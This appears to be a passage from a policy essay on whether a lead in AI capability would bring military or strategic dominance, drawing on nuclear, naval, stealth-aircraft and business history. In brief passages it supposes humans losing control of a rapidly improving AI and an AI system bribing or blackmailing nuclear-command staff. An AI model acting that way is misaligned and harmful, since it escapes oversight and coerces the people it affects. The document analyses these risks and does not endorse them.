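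*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, estimates that the United States has more than five million AI chips. Running the best reasoning models, these could generate several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. The paper notes that output on this scale has not yet changed the foundations of any nation's power, and suggests that either the models are not capable enough or nobody has found the right way to use them. Factory owners also had trouble finding the right way to use electricity, and at first they used it only to replace their existing central power source.

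The national security officials whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed often called adoption the deciding factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared an armed force that cannot absorb AI to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut. OpenAI sells AI to governments, so it has a reason to stress adoption, but it has much less reason to play down its products' achievements. This makes the admission about national power more credible.

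Even in software, where people use AI most heavily, much of the extra work does not result in software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. People still have to decide what to build, check it and persuade others to want it.

The work that AI doesn't speed up limits the advantage of a better model. Suppose that writing code takes 40% of the work on a release. A follower's model that halves the writing time cuts the total from 100 hours to 80. A leader's model that writes the code instantly cuts it to 60. The leader's model is far faster at writing code, but the leader finishes only a third more releases in the same time.

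Katzke and Futerman distinguish AGI from superintelligence. A state might profit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, even if it did not build it first. If AGI spreads gradually, as technology did in the Industrial Revolution, other states can probably keep rough military parity. A country that has the second-best models but adopts them most widely could then become stronger than the country with the best models.

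The evidence above is about AI that people have to learn to use. An AI system that could reorganise or run a factory by itself would remove much of the delay, and the figures cannot rule that out. They show that since 2023 a lead in capability has not been the same as a lead in output.

### The argument for a decisive military lead

No state has used a general AI system to defeat another major power, so claims about the military effects of an AI lead rest on argument. The best-known argument that a lead would be decisive is "The Free World Must Prevail", part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers that would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

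Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, which was dug in and about as large as the coalition force that attacked it. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, and Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, including in guided munitions, sensors and early stealth aircraft. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be worth as much.

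The military advantage from an AI lead depends heavily on the speed of progress. If the coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the Gulf War was 25 years, matching it with a two-year AI lead would require military technology to advance 12.5 times as fast as usual, which is close to the rate Aschenbrenner expects. With the eight-month lead that CAISI measured between American and Chinese models in May 2026, military technology would have to advance nearly 38 times as fast as usual. At ten times the usual speed, eight months would yield about seven years of progress, a much smaller advantage than the coalition had.

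Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of a few months might be decisive in an intelligence explosion, because the leader could have superhuman systems while the follower's were still at human level. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists a similar possibility among the reasons for concern, and adds that the leader could use its growing lead to interfere with its rivals' AI programmes. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, starts from the expectation that AGI will emerge within ten years and urges the free world to win the race.

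Katzke and Futerman say the case for racing to superintelligence requires that it increase military capability extremely rapidly and undermine nuclear deterrence. The increase would have to be rapid because other states could match a gradual one with projects of their own. They accept both conditions only for the sake of argument, to show that racing would be dangerous even if its advocates were right.

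Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead in AI capability would bring dominance. Advocates of racing seem to imagine a level of capability that defeats anyone at the level below. Progress may instead be continuous, so that a state at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. In that made-up example, a state eight months ahead would have to gain a level every 16 days to be 15 levels ahead. They therefore cut the payoff for racing alone in their table from 4 to 3, the same as when neither side races.

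A fast enough intelligence explosion would produce the gap. But both pairs of researchers point out that humans are most likely to lose control of AI when it improves that fast, and a state cannot hold a strategic advantage through systems it doesn't control. The speed that makes a short lead decisive therefore also makes the leading government less likely to benefit from it.

### Defeating a nuclear deterrent

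Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to launch a second strike. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, credit this ability with keeping the United States and the Soviet Union from total war, since either side could expect to be destroyed in return if it attacked. To overcome this deterrence, a country leading in AI would have to remove that expectation.

The political scientist James Fearon argues in Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that even if AGI made a country enormously richer, the country could not use its wealth to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first beating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% of the population of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.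 To conquer a nuclear-armed rival, a country would need either a strike that destroyed all the rival's nuclear weapons or a near-perfect defence against them.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could enable a country both to disable an enemy's nuclear forces and to intercept its missiles. He suggests that better sensors could find the quietest submarines and mobile launchers on land, while small, stealthy drones could sabotage nuclear forces from within. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. As an early example of such missile defence, he cites Iran's launch of 300 missiles at Israel, when Israeli, American and allied defences reportedly stopped 99% of them.

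Letting 1% of the missiles through is a minor failure when they carry conventional warheads, but in a nuclear attack it would have meant three nuclear missiles getting through. The table shows how effective an attacker would have to be against 300 warheads, assuming each warhead's survival is independent of the others'.

| Share destroyed before launch | Share of the rest intercepted | Chance that none gets through |
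|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% |

Warheads can survive in groups, which makes the last row less promising for the attacker than it looks. Missing a single submarine might leave 50 warheads intact, and a shield that stops 99% of warheads has only a 61% chance of stopping all 50.

Fearon argues that an attacker could not know how likely a disarming strike was to work, even if AI greatly improved the plan. Its forces would have to hit submarines, trucks, aircraft and buried stockpiles at almost the same moment, through thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse against the real target. The defender could also make the strike harder with decoys, or bypass missile defences by hiding weapons at sea or smuggling them into the attacker's cities. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about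 American missile defence.

Pruet and colleagues offer a scenario that fits Fearon's argument less well. Suppose that by 2030 AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress. The last of the twelve planned US Columbia-class submarines would not yet have been deployed, but sensing would already be some fifty years beyond what planners expected at the end of that submarine's life. They use the example to show how little time navies might have to adapt, and they don't predict that it will happen. The attacker would also still have to sink every submarine at once. But a defender can't always respond quickly to better sensors, because new submarines take decades to design and build.

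Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that Fearon dismisses superintelligence too easily, because a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses once were. Two of the three also wrote the paper against racing, so everyone in this disagreement opposes a race. Fearon would presumably repeat the argument in his chapter that if writers may credit AGI with any power consistent with physics, no policy can protect anyone. He also argues there that racing would then make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

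His argument is strongest against a leader that wants to be sure of success before it attacks. A government that already expected a war might accept a 10% chance of losing a city. Rendall and colleagues also point out that the fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis, even if such a strike were impossible. So a lead could make nuclear war more likely even if it gave the leader no usable military power.

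### Building the weapons in time

A design for a better weapon has to pass through factories, budgets, training and military doctrine. Fearon says each stage involves thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests and private information, and he sees no reason to expect intelligence alone to make them agree. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a similar view from Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and doubt that states can quickly turn AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many of the important weapons, and the robotics that could mass-produce them has advanced slowly.

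Slow production does not shorten a lead by itself, because the follower's factories are slow too. If two countries each need 20 months to produce and field a new kind of drone after designing it, and one finishes its design eight months before the other, it also fields the drone eight months earlier. But the delay still hurts the leader, because it gives the follower 20 months to notice the programme, steal the design or prepare a cheap countermeasure.

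The follower may also build faster. If it needed only 10 months, it would have the drone in service two months before the leader. Aschenbrenner expects China to be able to outbuild the United States, and notes that in a decade China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. His case for American dominance therefore depends on robots that build factories, or on a weapon that needs no factories, such as hacking that disables an enemy's armed forces.

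Theft could end a lead before it becomes market, economic or military power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security, on which the top level means withstanding the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. People in the field generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3. Aschenbrenner also considers their security weak, and thought in 2024 that China could easily steal the key algorithms. He concludes that the United States must lock down its laboratories, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it could do so within months.

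A rival that cannot catch up could try to stop the leader by sabotage or by bombing data centres. Katzke and Futerman see three ways a state could race without a serious risk of war: its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, might not know about the project, or might expect to win themselves. Katzke and Futerman think a project of the required scale is unlikely to stay secret. If rivals expect to win, the race is close and the state's own victory is in doubt.

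Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a strike might not destroy the programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But they think clear signs of an intelligence explosion could lead a government to risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The two countries could also fight over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

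The leader might interfere first, as IAPS suggests, and so lengthen its lead. That would be the most direct way to turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one, but the leader would have to attack a nuclear-armed state before its own weapons were ready.

### Winning a war and getting one's way

In a post on decisive strategic advantage for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz argues that being much more powerful is often not enough. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but it failed to install or keep the governments it wanted.

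The two American wars against Iraq are cited on both sides of the debate. In 1991 the coalition wanted to drive an army out of Kuwait, and its technology was decisive. From 2003 the aim was to change how Iraq was governed, and even better technology was not decisive. An AI lead that destroyed a rival's forces might leave its owner in the second situation, with far more people to control. Aschenbrenner would answer that robotic police and mass surveillance could control them, but turning an AI lead into that kind of control would be a further, expensive step.

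Mateusz's other example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age tools and have driven off every attempt at contact. The comparison is weak, as Mateusz half admits, because nobody stands to gain much from the island. A government that expected its rival to dominate the world would try much harder.

There is a wide range of outcomes between parity and world domination. A leader might get better terms in negotiations, or be confident of winning a war but only with heavy losses. Fearon's argument suggests that against a nuclear power the leader would mostly be confined to this range, and that the outcome of a crisis would depend on which side cared more about the stakes. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally have no such protection. A lead could be decisive over them long before it was decisive over China or the United States,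 and a rival may reasonably fear losing its influence over those countries even if it is safe from invasion.

### Finding software flaws

Hacking is the closest thing to an observed case of a capability lead becoming power, since it needs no factories and institutes have tested it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about a dozen large technology, security and finance organisations and to some 40 others that build or maintain important software. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

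Anthropic also measured how often its models could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. A modest gain in general ability was apparently enough to make attacks that had almost never worked succeed regularly.

The lead over other American companies was brief, because later that month OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which did about as well in AISI's hacking tests. The lead over open-weight models lasted longer but had shrunk within about three months. Kimi K3, released in July, managed one complete attack on a simulated company network, though it was still far behind the best American models at attacking Chrome.

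Defenders used this interval unevenly. When Anthropic announced the model, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed. Two weeks later, Mozilla released a version of Firefox that fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview. Most browsers update themselves within days, but a hospital scanner or a power station may run the same software for years, so three months of warning was probably of little use to the owners of such equipment.

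Patching a browser also protects people in both China and the United States, so a leader that reports the flaws it finds gives up much of its relative gain. A leader that kept the flaws secret for spying would gain more, but its stock of usable flaws would shrink as rivals' models found them and they were patched. Its lasting gain would be whatever its spies had put inside other networks by then.

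Attacking AISI's simulated network is much easier than disarming a country, partly because the network has no defenders fighting back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even in wars between states with strong hacking forces, very few cyberattacks have done severe damage. Fearon concludes that an attack cutting a government off from its nuclear forces would have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would have to follow it with a physical strike or overthrow the government. Damage to the weapons themselves could take longer to repair. Fearon recommends keeping nuclear command systems physically separate from other networks, but that would not stop an AI system that could bribe or blackmail the people who run them. Published evaluations do not cover such attacks on real nuclear forces, and a government that had tested one would have strong reason to keep the result secret.

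## Earlier technological leads in war and industry

Governments kept secrets about earlier weapons too, but historians have had decades to work out how long those leads lasted, how the leaders lost them and what they gained. The leads varied widely across three well-studied weapons.

| Weapon | Leader | First rival to match it | Length of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleship | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 2 years 10 months |
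| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Stealth aircraft in service | United States, 1983 | China, 2017 | About 34 years |

### Growing certainty about the atomic bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to illustrate what happens when a race comes to seem more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell how far extra investment would improve a country's chances, so Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that contest decisiveness (m) seemed low. American, German and Soviet scientists kept publishing important results about nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. It then spent far more and put less weight on safety. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that the first test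 might ignite the atmosphere, but the government went ahead with it in July 1945.

The sequence fits the theory, but *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) gives details that suggest other explanations. Germany started a secret nuclear project in April 1939, when uncertainty was greatest. In the United States, much of the delay came from one official, who filed away a British report on the bomb's feasibility without showing it to his scientists. A physicist from the British programme flew over to find out why nobody had replied. The new certainty was also only partial, since the British report put the cost of a uranium plant at $20 million and the American plants cost more than 40 times as much.

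Fear of Germany also mattered. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. His regret concerns how terrible losing would have been, which is the winner's advantage (W), rather than how sharply extra effort shifted the odds (m). In the race models, raising either W or m makes states less careful, so a historian who sees a government take more risks cannot tell which has risen. The Trinity test is also a weaker example of cutting corners than it seems, because Teller's colleagues had already calculated that it was very unlikely to set the atmosphere on fire.

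### How the United States lost its monopoly

Historians often estimate that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by one to two years. Without it, the American monopoly might have lasted five or six years instead of four. By September 1941 the Soviets had a summary of the British report finished that July. In March 1943 they learned that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb, about two years after American scientists first isolated the element. In October 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gave them a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

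Ord thinks that one of the most important secrets was that an atomic bomb could work. A government deciding whether to pay for one risked losing everything it spent if the project failed, much as losing bidders do in an all-pay auction. Hiroshima removed that doubt, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately. OpenAI's announcement of o1 gave its competitors a similar clue, though the stakes were much lower.

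Official openness also helped the Soviets, though less than the Americans feared. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published the Smyth Report, which described much of the project but left out the most sensitive details. The first edition accidentally included a sentence about reactor poisoning, a problem that can shut a reactor down. The government cut the sentence from the second edition, and the Soviets discovered how important it was by comparing the two editions sentence by sentence.

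Even with Fuchs's description, the Soviets needed almost four more years to build a bomb. They were short of uranium, and by the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. Uranium that Soviet troops found in Germany brought their first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. The ore monopoly could not have lasted, because low-grade ore is plentiful. But knowledge was a small part of the cost of a bomb, with scientific work making up only 8% of the cost of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme.

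Unlike a stolen blueprint, a stolen AI model works immediately, but the thief still needs chips to run it, just as a country with a stolen bomb design still needs uranium and reactors. If the leader can run a million copies of the model, a thief with a tenth as many chips can run 100,000 copies of the same quality.

Based on the Soviet spying at Los Alamos, Ord expects key AI ideas to reach rivals between two months and two years after a breakthrough, even with security as tight as it was there. He admits that only the Soviets spied so successfully, partly because many Western scientists sympathised with communism. His estimate therefore seems to show how fast ideas could leak rather than how fast they will, but AI companies have looser security than Los Alamos had, and their staff change employers far more often.

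The lag also depends on which follower one looks at. Ord's dates for five powers imply these gaps behind the United States, in years:

| Weapon | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 4 | 7 | 15 | 19 |
| Fusion bomb | 1 | 5 | 16 | 15 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1 | 9 | 26 | 12 |

The Soviet Union caught up faster on the hydrogen bomb than on the atomic bomb because it already had the reactors, the scientists and the political commitment. However, its 1953 fusion test got most of its power from fission, and it did not test a true fusion bomb until two years later. Britain eventually got a long-range missile by buying one from the United States. A leader can therefore be only a year ahead of its closest rival and decades ahead of everyone else.

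### What the monopoly gained

For most of its four-year nuclear monopoly, the United States had few bombs to threaten anyone with, and fewer than its own planners thought necessary. In September 1945 the US Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466. According to the US Department of Energy (1993), the stockpile was 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. It passed the minimum request only in 1949, the year the monopoly ended, when it reached 170. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures, 110 bombs in 1948 and 235 in 1949, but by that count too the monopoly was nearly over before the air force had its minimum.

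President Truman expected the U.S. nuclear monopoly to bring a great geopolitical advantage, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, but Stalin saw the bombing of Japan as directed against the Soviet Union and became more hostile. During the monopoly the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe, and from June 1948 to May 1949 it blockaded West Berlin. The Western powers supplied the city by air until Stalin gave up. Warren and Siracusa (2021) write in *The End of the U.S. Nuclear Monopoly* that all Western military strategies against Soviet aggression relied on the bomb. It may have discouraged a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, but nobody knows whether Stalin would have invaded without it.

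In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) tried to measure what nuclear weapons add to a threat. They studied 210 occasions between 1918 and 2001 when a state demanded a change and threatened force. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the threatening state did not have to use force.

| Outcome | Nuclear states | Non-nuclear states |
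|---|---|---|
| Threats that succeeded | 20% | 32% |
| Predicted success, other factors held equal | 29% | 41% |
| Predicted success against a non-nuclear target | 24% | 40% |
| Threats backed by a show of military force | 78% | 74% |

Nuclear states did no better, and the difference in the second row is not statistically significant. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing territory or rescuing hostages, and that using them would harm the attacker far more than such goals are worth, so targets know to ignore the implied threat. They also checked whether nuclear states fail because they make harder demands, but only 51% of those states' threats concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72% for other states.

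Their data contain little about the American nuclear monopoly. The list of failed threats by nuclear states has no American entry before 1964. The poor record of nuclear states against non-nuclear ones comes from later disputes, such as Britain's demand that Argentina leave the Falkland Islands in 1982.

Matthew Kroenig reached the opposite conclusion in 2013. In 52 pairs of opposing nuclear states in crises, he found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. His later chapter *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes* estimates that the superior side is more than ten times as likely to achieve its basic goals. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85% of the observations in the database he used contain no coercive threat. For instance, the database records a hostage rescue in the Congo in 1964 as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States had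 demanded nothing from the Soviets. Kroenig replied on the blog Duck of Minerva that scholars have long accepted the database and that his result survives many checks. But the 52 pairs come from only 20 crises, so they are not 52 independent pieces of evidence. The United States was also often the superior side, which makes it hard to separate the effect of its nuclear arsenal from the effects of its wealth and other forces.

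Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, looked at what leaders said and did in four crises that advocates of nuclear superiority cite, including Cuba in 1962. They conclude that leaders found superiority irrelevant at best and a dangerous pressure at worst. Both sides had nuclear weapons in those crises, so the argument applies to having a larger arsenal, not a monopoly.

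*Compelling with the Bomb?* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) argues that both camps are wrong because states choose which crises to enter. A target that expects a nuclear threat but stays in the crisis is probably very determined, so the balance of weapons does not predict who will give way, though it should matter more when the threat comes as a surprise. The paper counts only ten explicit or tacit nuclear threats to compel a change since 1945, of which about three succeeded. One success was against Japan, which had gone to war without knowing it might face a nuclear weapon. With so few cases, a true success rate of 10% or 60% would also be consistent with the record.

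For AI, the surprise cases are the most worrying, since a government might keep a very capable system secret until it needed it. However, a state that demonstrated a new way into its rival's networks would show the rival what to repair, whereas the United States could demonstrate the bomb twice without making the next one any less destructive. But a government could also use AI for small-scale spying or sabotage, and threats to do so are more believable than threats to destroy a city. The weak record of nuclear coercion should therefore only partly reassure a state that expects to lose an AI race.

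### Dreadnoughts

HMS *Dreadnought* made existing battleships obsolete because it carried ten heavy guns instead of the usual four and its steam turbines made it faster than its rivals. Britain built it in little more than a year, partly because its naval leaders knew that the United States and Japan were planning similar ships. But the new design reduced the value of Britain's large fleet of older battleships, so Germany was closer to catching up than before.

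Germany commissioned its first equivalent of Britain's *Dreadnought*, the *Nassau*, less than three years later. It copied the guns quickly but kept the older type of engine until 1912, and it had to widen the canal between its Baltic and North Sea ports for the bigger ships. British politicians panicked in 1909 over reports that Germany was secretly speeding up construction. The Admiralty asked for six new ships, and Parliament funded eight.

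Britain lost its lead in warship design but still had more ships. When war began in 1914, it had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers (a faster type with thinner armour) to Germany's 17. Germany's surface fleet spent most of the war in port, while Britain blockaded the country. Being first mattered much less than having more shipyards and being willing to outspend Germany. If AI models become easy to copy and chips stay scarce, power could similarly depend on how many systems each side can run.

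### Stealth aircraft

Stealth aircraft use special shapes and coatings to reflect very little radar back to the enemy. The basic theory came from the Soviet Union, which fell behind the United States in this technology. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published equations in 1962 for how radar waves scatter from edges, and engineers at the American company Lockheed used a translation in the 1970s to design the F-117, which entered service in 1983.

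Rivals had several chances to learn from the Americans. Serbian forces shot down an F-117 in 1999, and a Chinese businessman admitted in 2016 to helping hackers steal data about American military aircraft. Still, China's J-20 did not enter service until 2017, 12 years after the F-22, the American fighter it most resembles. The J-20 first flew with Russian engines because China had trouble making good enough engines itself.

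The US lead in stealth aircraft was useful, though perhaps less so than the US Air Force claimed. The Air Force credited the F-117 with about 40% of the strategic targets struck in the 1991 Gulf War, on only 2% of the sorties. Government auditors later estimated that 41% to 60% of the aircraft's bombs had hit, compared with the official figure of 80%. The United States used its stealth aircraft against Iraq and Serbia, but never against a major power.

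China expanded production quickly once it had mastered the J-20's design. By 2025, outside estimates put its J-20 fleet at around 300, more than the 187 F-22s the United States had put into service, although the Americans also had hundreds of the newer F-35. A follower with a large industrial base may therefore take a long time to build its first comparable unit but then catch up quickly in numbers.

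### Why some weapons are harder to copy

Michael Horowitz, in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that who adopts a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Money is a smaller obstacle when the technology also has civilian uses. Nuclear weapons need a great deal of money but less reorganisation. Aircraft carriers need a great deal of both, and few navies have ever run them well. Suicide bombing costs very little, but long-established armed groups such as the Provisional IRA never took it up. The harder an innovation is to adopt, the fewer states copy it and the longer the early adopters keep their advantage.

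By this account, many armed forces should have access to good AI models. Only a few organisations can pay to train a leading model, but running a copied one is much cheaper, and civilian customers pay for most of the development. Armed forces will differ more in whether they change their training, procurement and chains of command to use these models. An army that reorganises well could keep its advantage after its rivals have the same software.

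In a 2019 article in *International Security*, Andrea and Mauro Gilli compared Germany's imitation of the *Dreadnought* with China's imitation of American stealth fighters. They argue that weapons have become so much more complex that imitation is now harder, despite globalisation and cyber espionage. German shipyards and engineering firms already had most of the skills they needed to build a dreadnought. By contrast, much of the knowledge needed to build a stealth fighter exists only in the experience of a company's engineers, so it cannot be obtained by stealing files.

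Two cases cannot prove a trend, and the two chosen differ in many ways besides complexity. The argument also does not apply to stolen model weights, which can be used without skilled industrial workers such as welders. Developing successive models is more like building aircraft, because it relies on specialised chip clusters and staff who know which experiments failed. Yet Chinese developers have trailed American models by months, while the J-20 followed the F-22 by 12 years. AI methods evidently spread far more easily, through publication, hiring and distillation, than the skills needed to make jet engines.

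### Spreading a technology through an economy

Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that the long-run winners are the countries that spread a general-purpose technology across many industries, and that historians have paid too much attention to who invents or dominates a new industry. Germany led the world in synthetic dyes in the late nineteenth century, but the United States rose further by using machine tools to make interchangeable parts in one industry after another. In the 1980s Japan overtook the United States in memory chips, and many Americans expected their country to lose its economic lead. The United States kept its lead, and Ding attributes this to American universities training far more people to put computers to use than Japanese universities did.

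Ding's history supports the view of officials who told Pruet and colleagues that adoption would be the deciding factor in AI. But the contests he studied lasted decades and concerned productivity, so they do not rule out an AI system that gives its owner a military advantage, as the atomic bomb did, before most firms have learned to use it.

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn measured how slowly 15 technologies spread across 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Steamships took more than a century, while the internet took less than ten years. Differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

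The 45-year average includes many poor countries, so it is a bad guide to how quickly a rival great power would adopt AI. The downward trend is more relevant, since AI reaches users through existing networks and devices. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that the lag before countries start using a technology has shrunk, but that rich and poor countries have diverged in how intensively they use it. Using AI intensively takes large numbers of chips, so a country could get the best models almost immediately and remain far behind in how much it uses them.

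### First movers in business

Early studies of business pioneers suggested that being first brings a large advantage, with pioneers holding market shares of about 30%. Those studies mostly drew on surveys of existing companies, so they left out pioneers that had gone bankrupt. They also let companies classify themselves as pioneers.

Golder and Tellis corrected both problems in 1993 by going back to sources from the time for about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They found that 47% of pioneers had failed and that the average pioneer had a market share of 10%. Pioneers still led in only 11% of categories. Of the companies that took the lead while the market was young, only 8% failed, and their average share was 28%, although they entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. Chux disposable nappies, for example, were on sale more than 25 years before Pampers, which many people think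 of as the first.

In a 1981 study of 48 new products, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner found that imitators spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long. At that rate, a rival that started copying a one-year AI project on the day of its release would finish a little over eight months later. That is close to the lag CAISI found between American and Chinese models in May 2026, but the match may be a coincidence, since AI developers don't wait for a release before they start work.

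Lieberman and Montgomery's 1988 review of first-mover advantages describes how pioneers can stay ahead by buying up scarce resources before others realise their value. This fits AI unusually well. An AI company that reserves several years of chip production and electricity could keep a lead that it would otherwise lose to copying. But it has to outbid companies such as Google and Microsoft, which can pay for chips with income from their other businesses. A government can also forbid exports to its rival, as the United States has done with its most advanced chips.

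Business evidence is less useful for judging the consequences of losing an AI race. When a pioneering company fails, its shareholders lose their investment and its employees find other jobs, but no competitor can use its market share to stop them from ever starting another company.

### The races nobody remembers

Golder and Tellis's correction applies to military history too. People remember races that were close, or that seemed close at the time. Suppose 20 of 100 technological leads lasted about a year and 80 lasted decades. If historians wrote about 90% of the short leads and 10% of the long ones, readers would know of 18 short leads and 8 long ones, and would wrongly conclude that most leads are short.

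A large or hidden lead can keep a race from starting. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but chose not to risk a race, which fits models in which a follower gives up. South Africa secretly built six bombs between 1979 and 1990, and its rivals did not race because they did not know how far behind they were. Secrecy can therefore prevent a race as well as intensify one.

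The choice of cases can also exaggerate how decisive leads are. People remember the Gulf War because it was so one-sided, and an advocate of racing who starts with such wars will find that leads are decisive. Ord's dates come from a longer list in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which suggests that the leader in a strategic technology has typically been a few months to a few years ahead of its nearest rival. Bostrom's list consists of technologies that several powers wanted and eventually built. It is a reasonable starting point for AI, because the United States and China are both trying to build it, but it would be a misleading guide to how long the United States could stay ahead of a country that had already given up.
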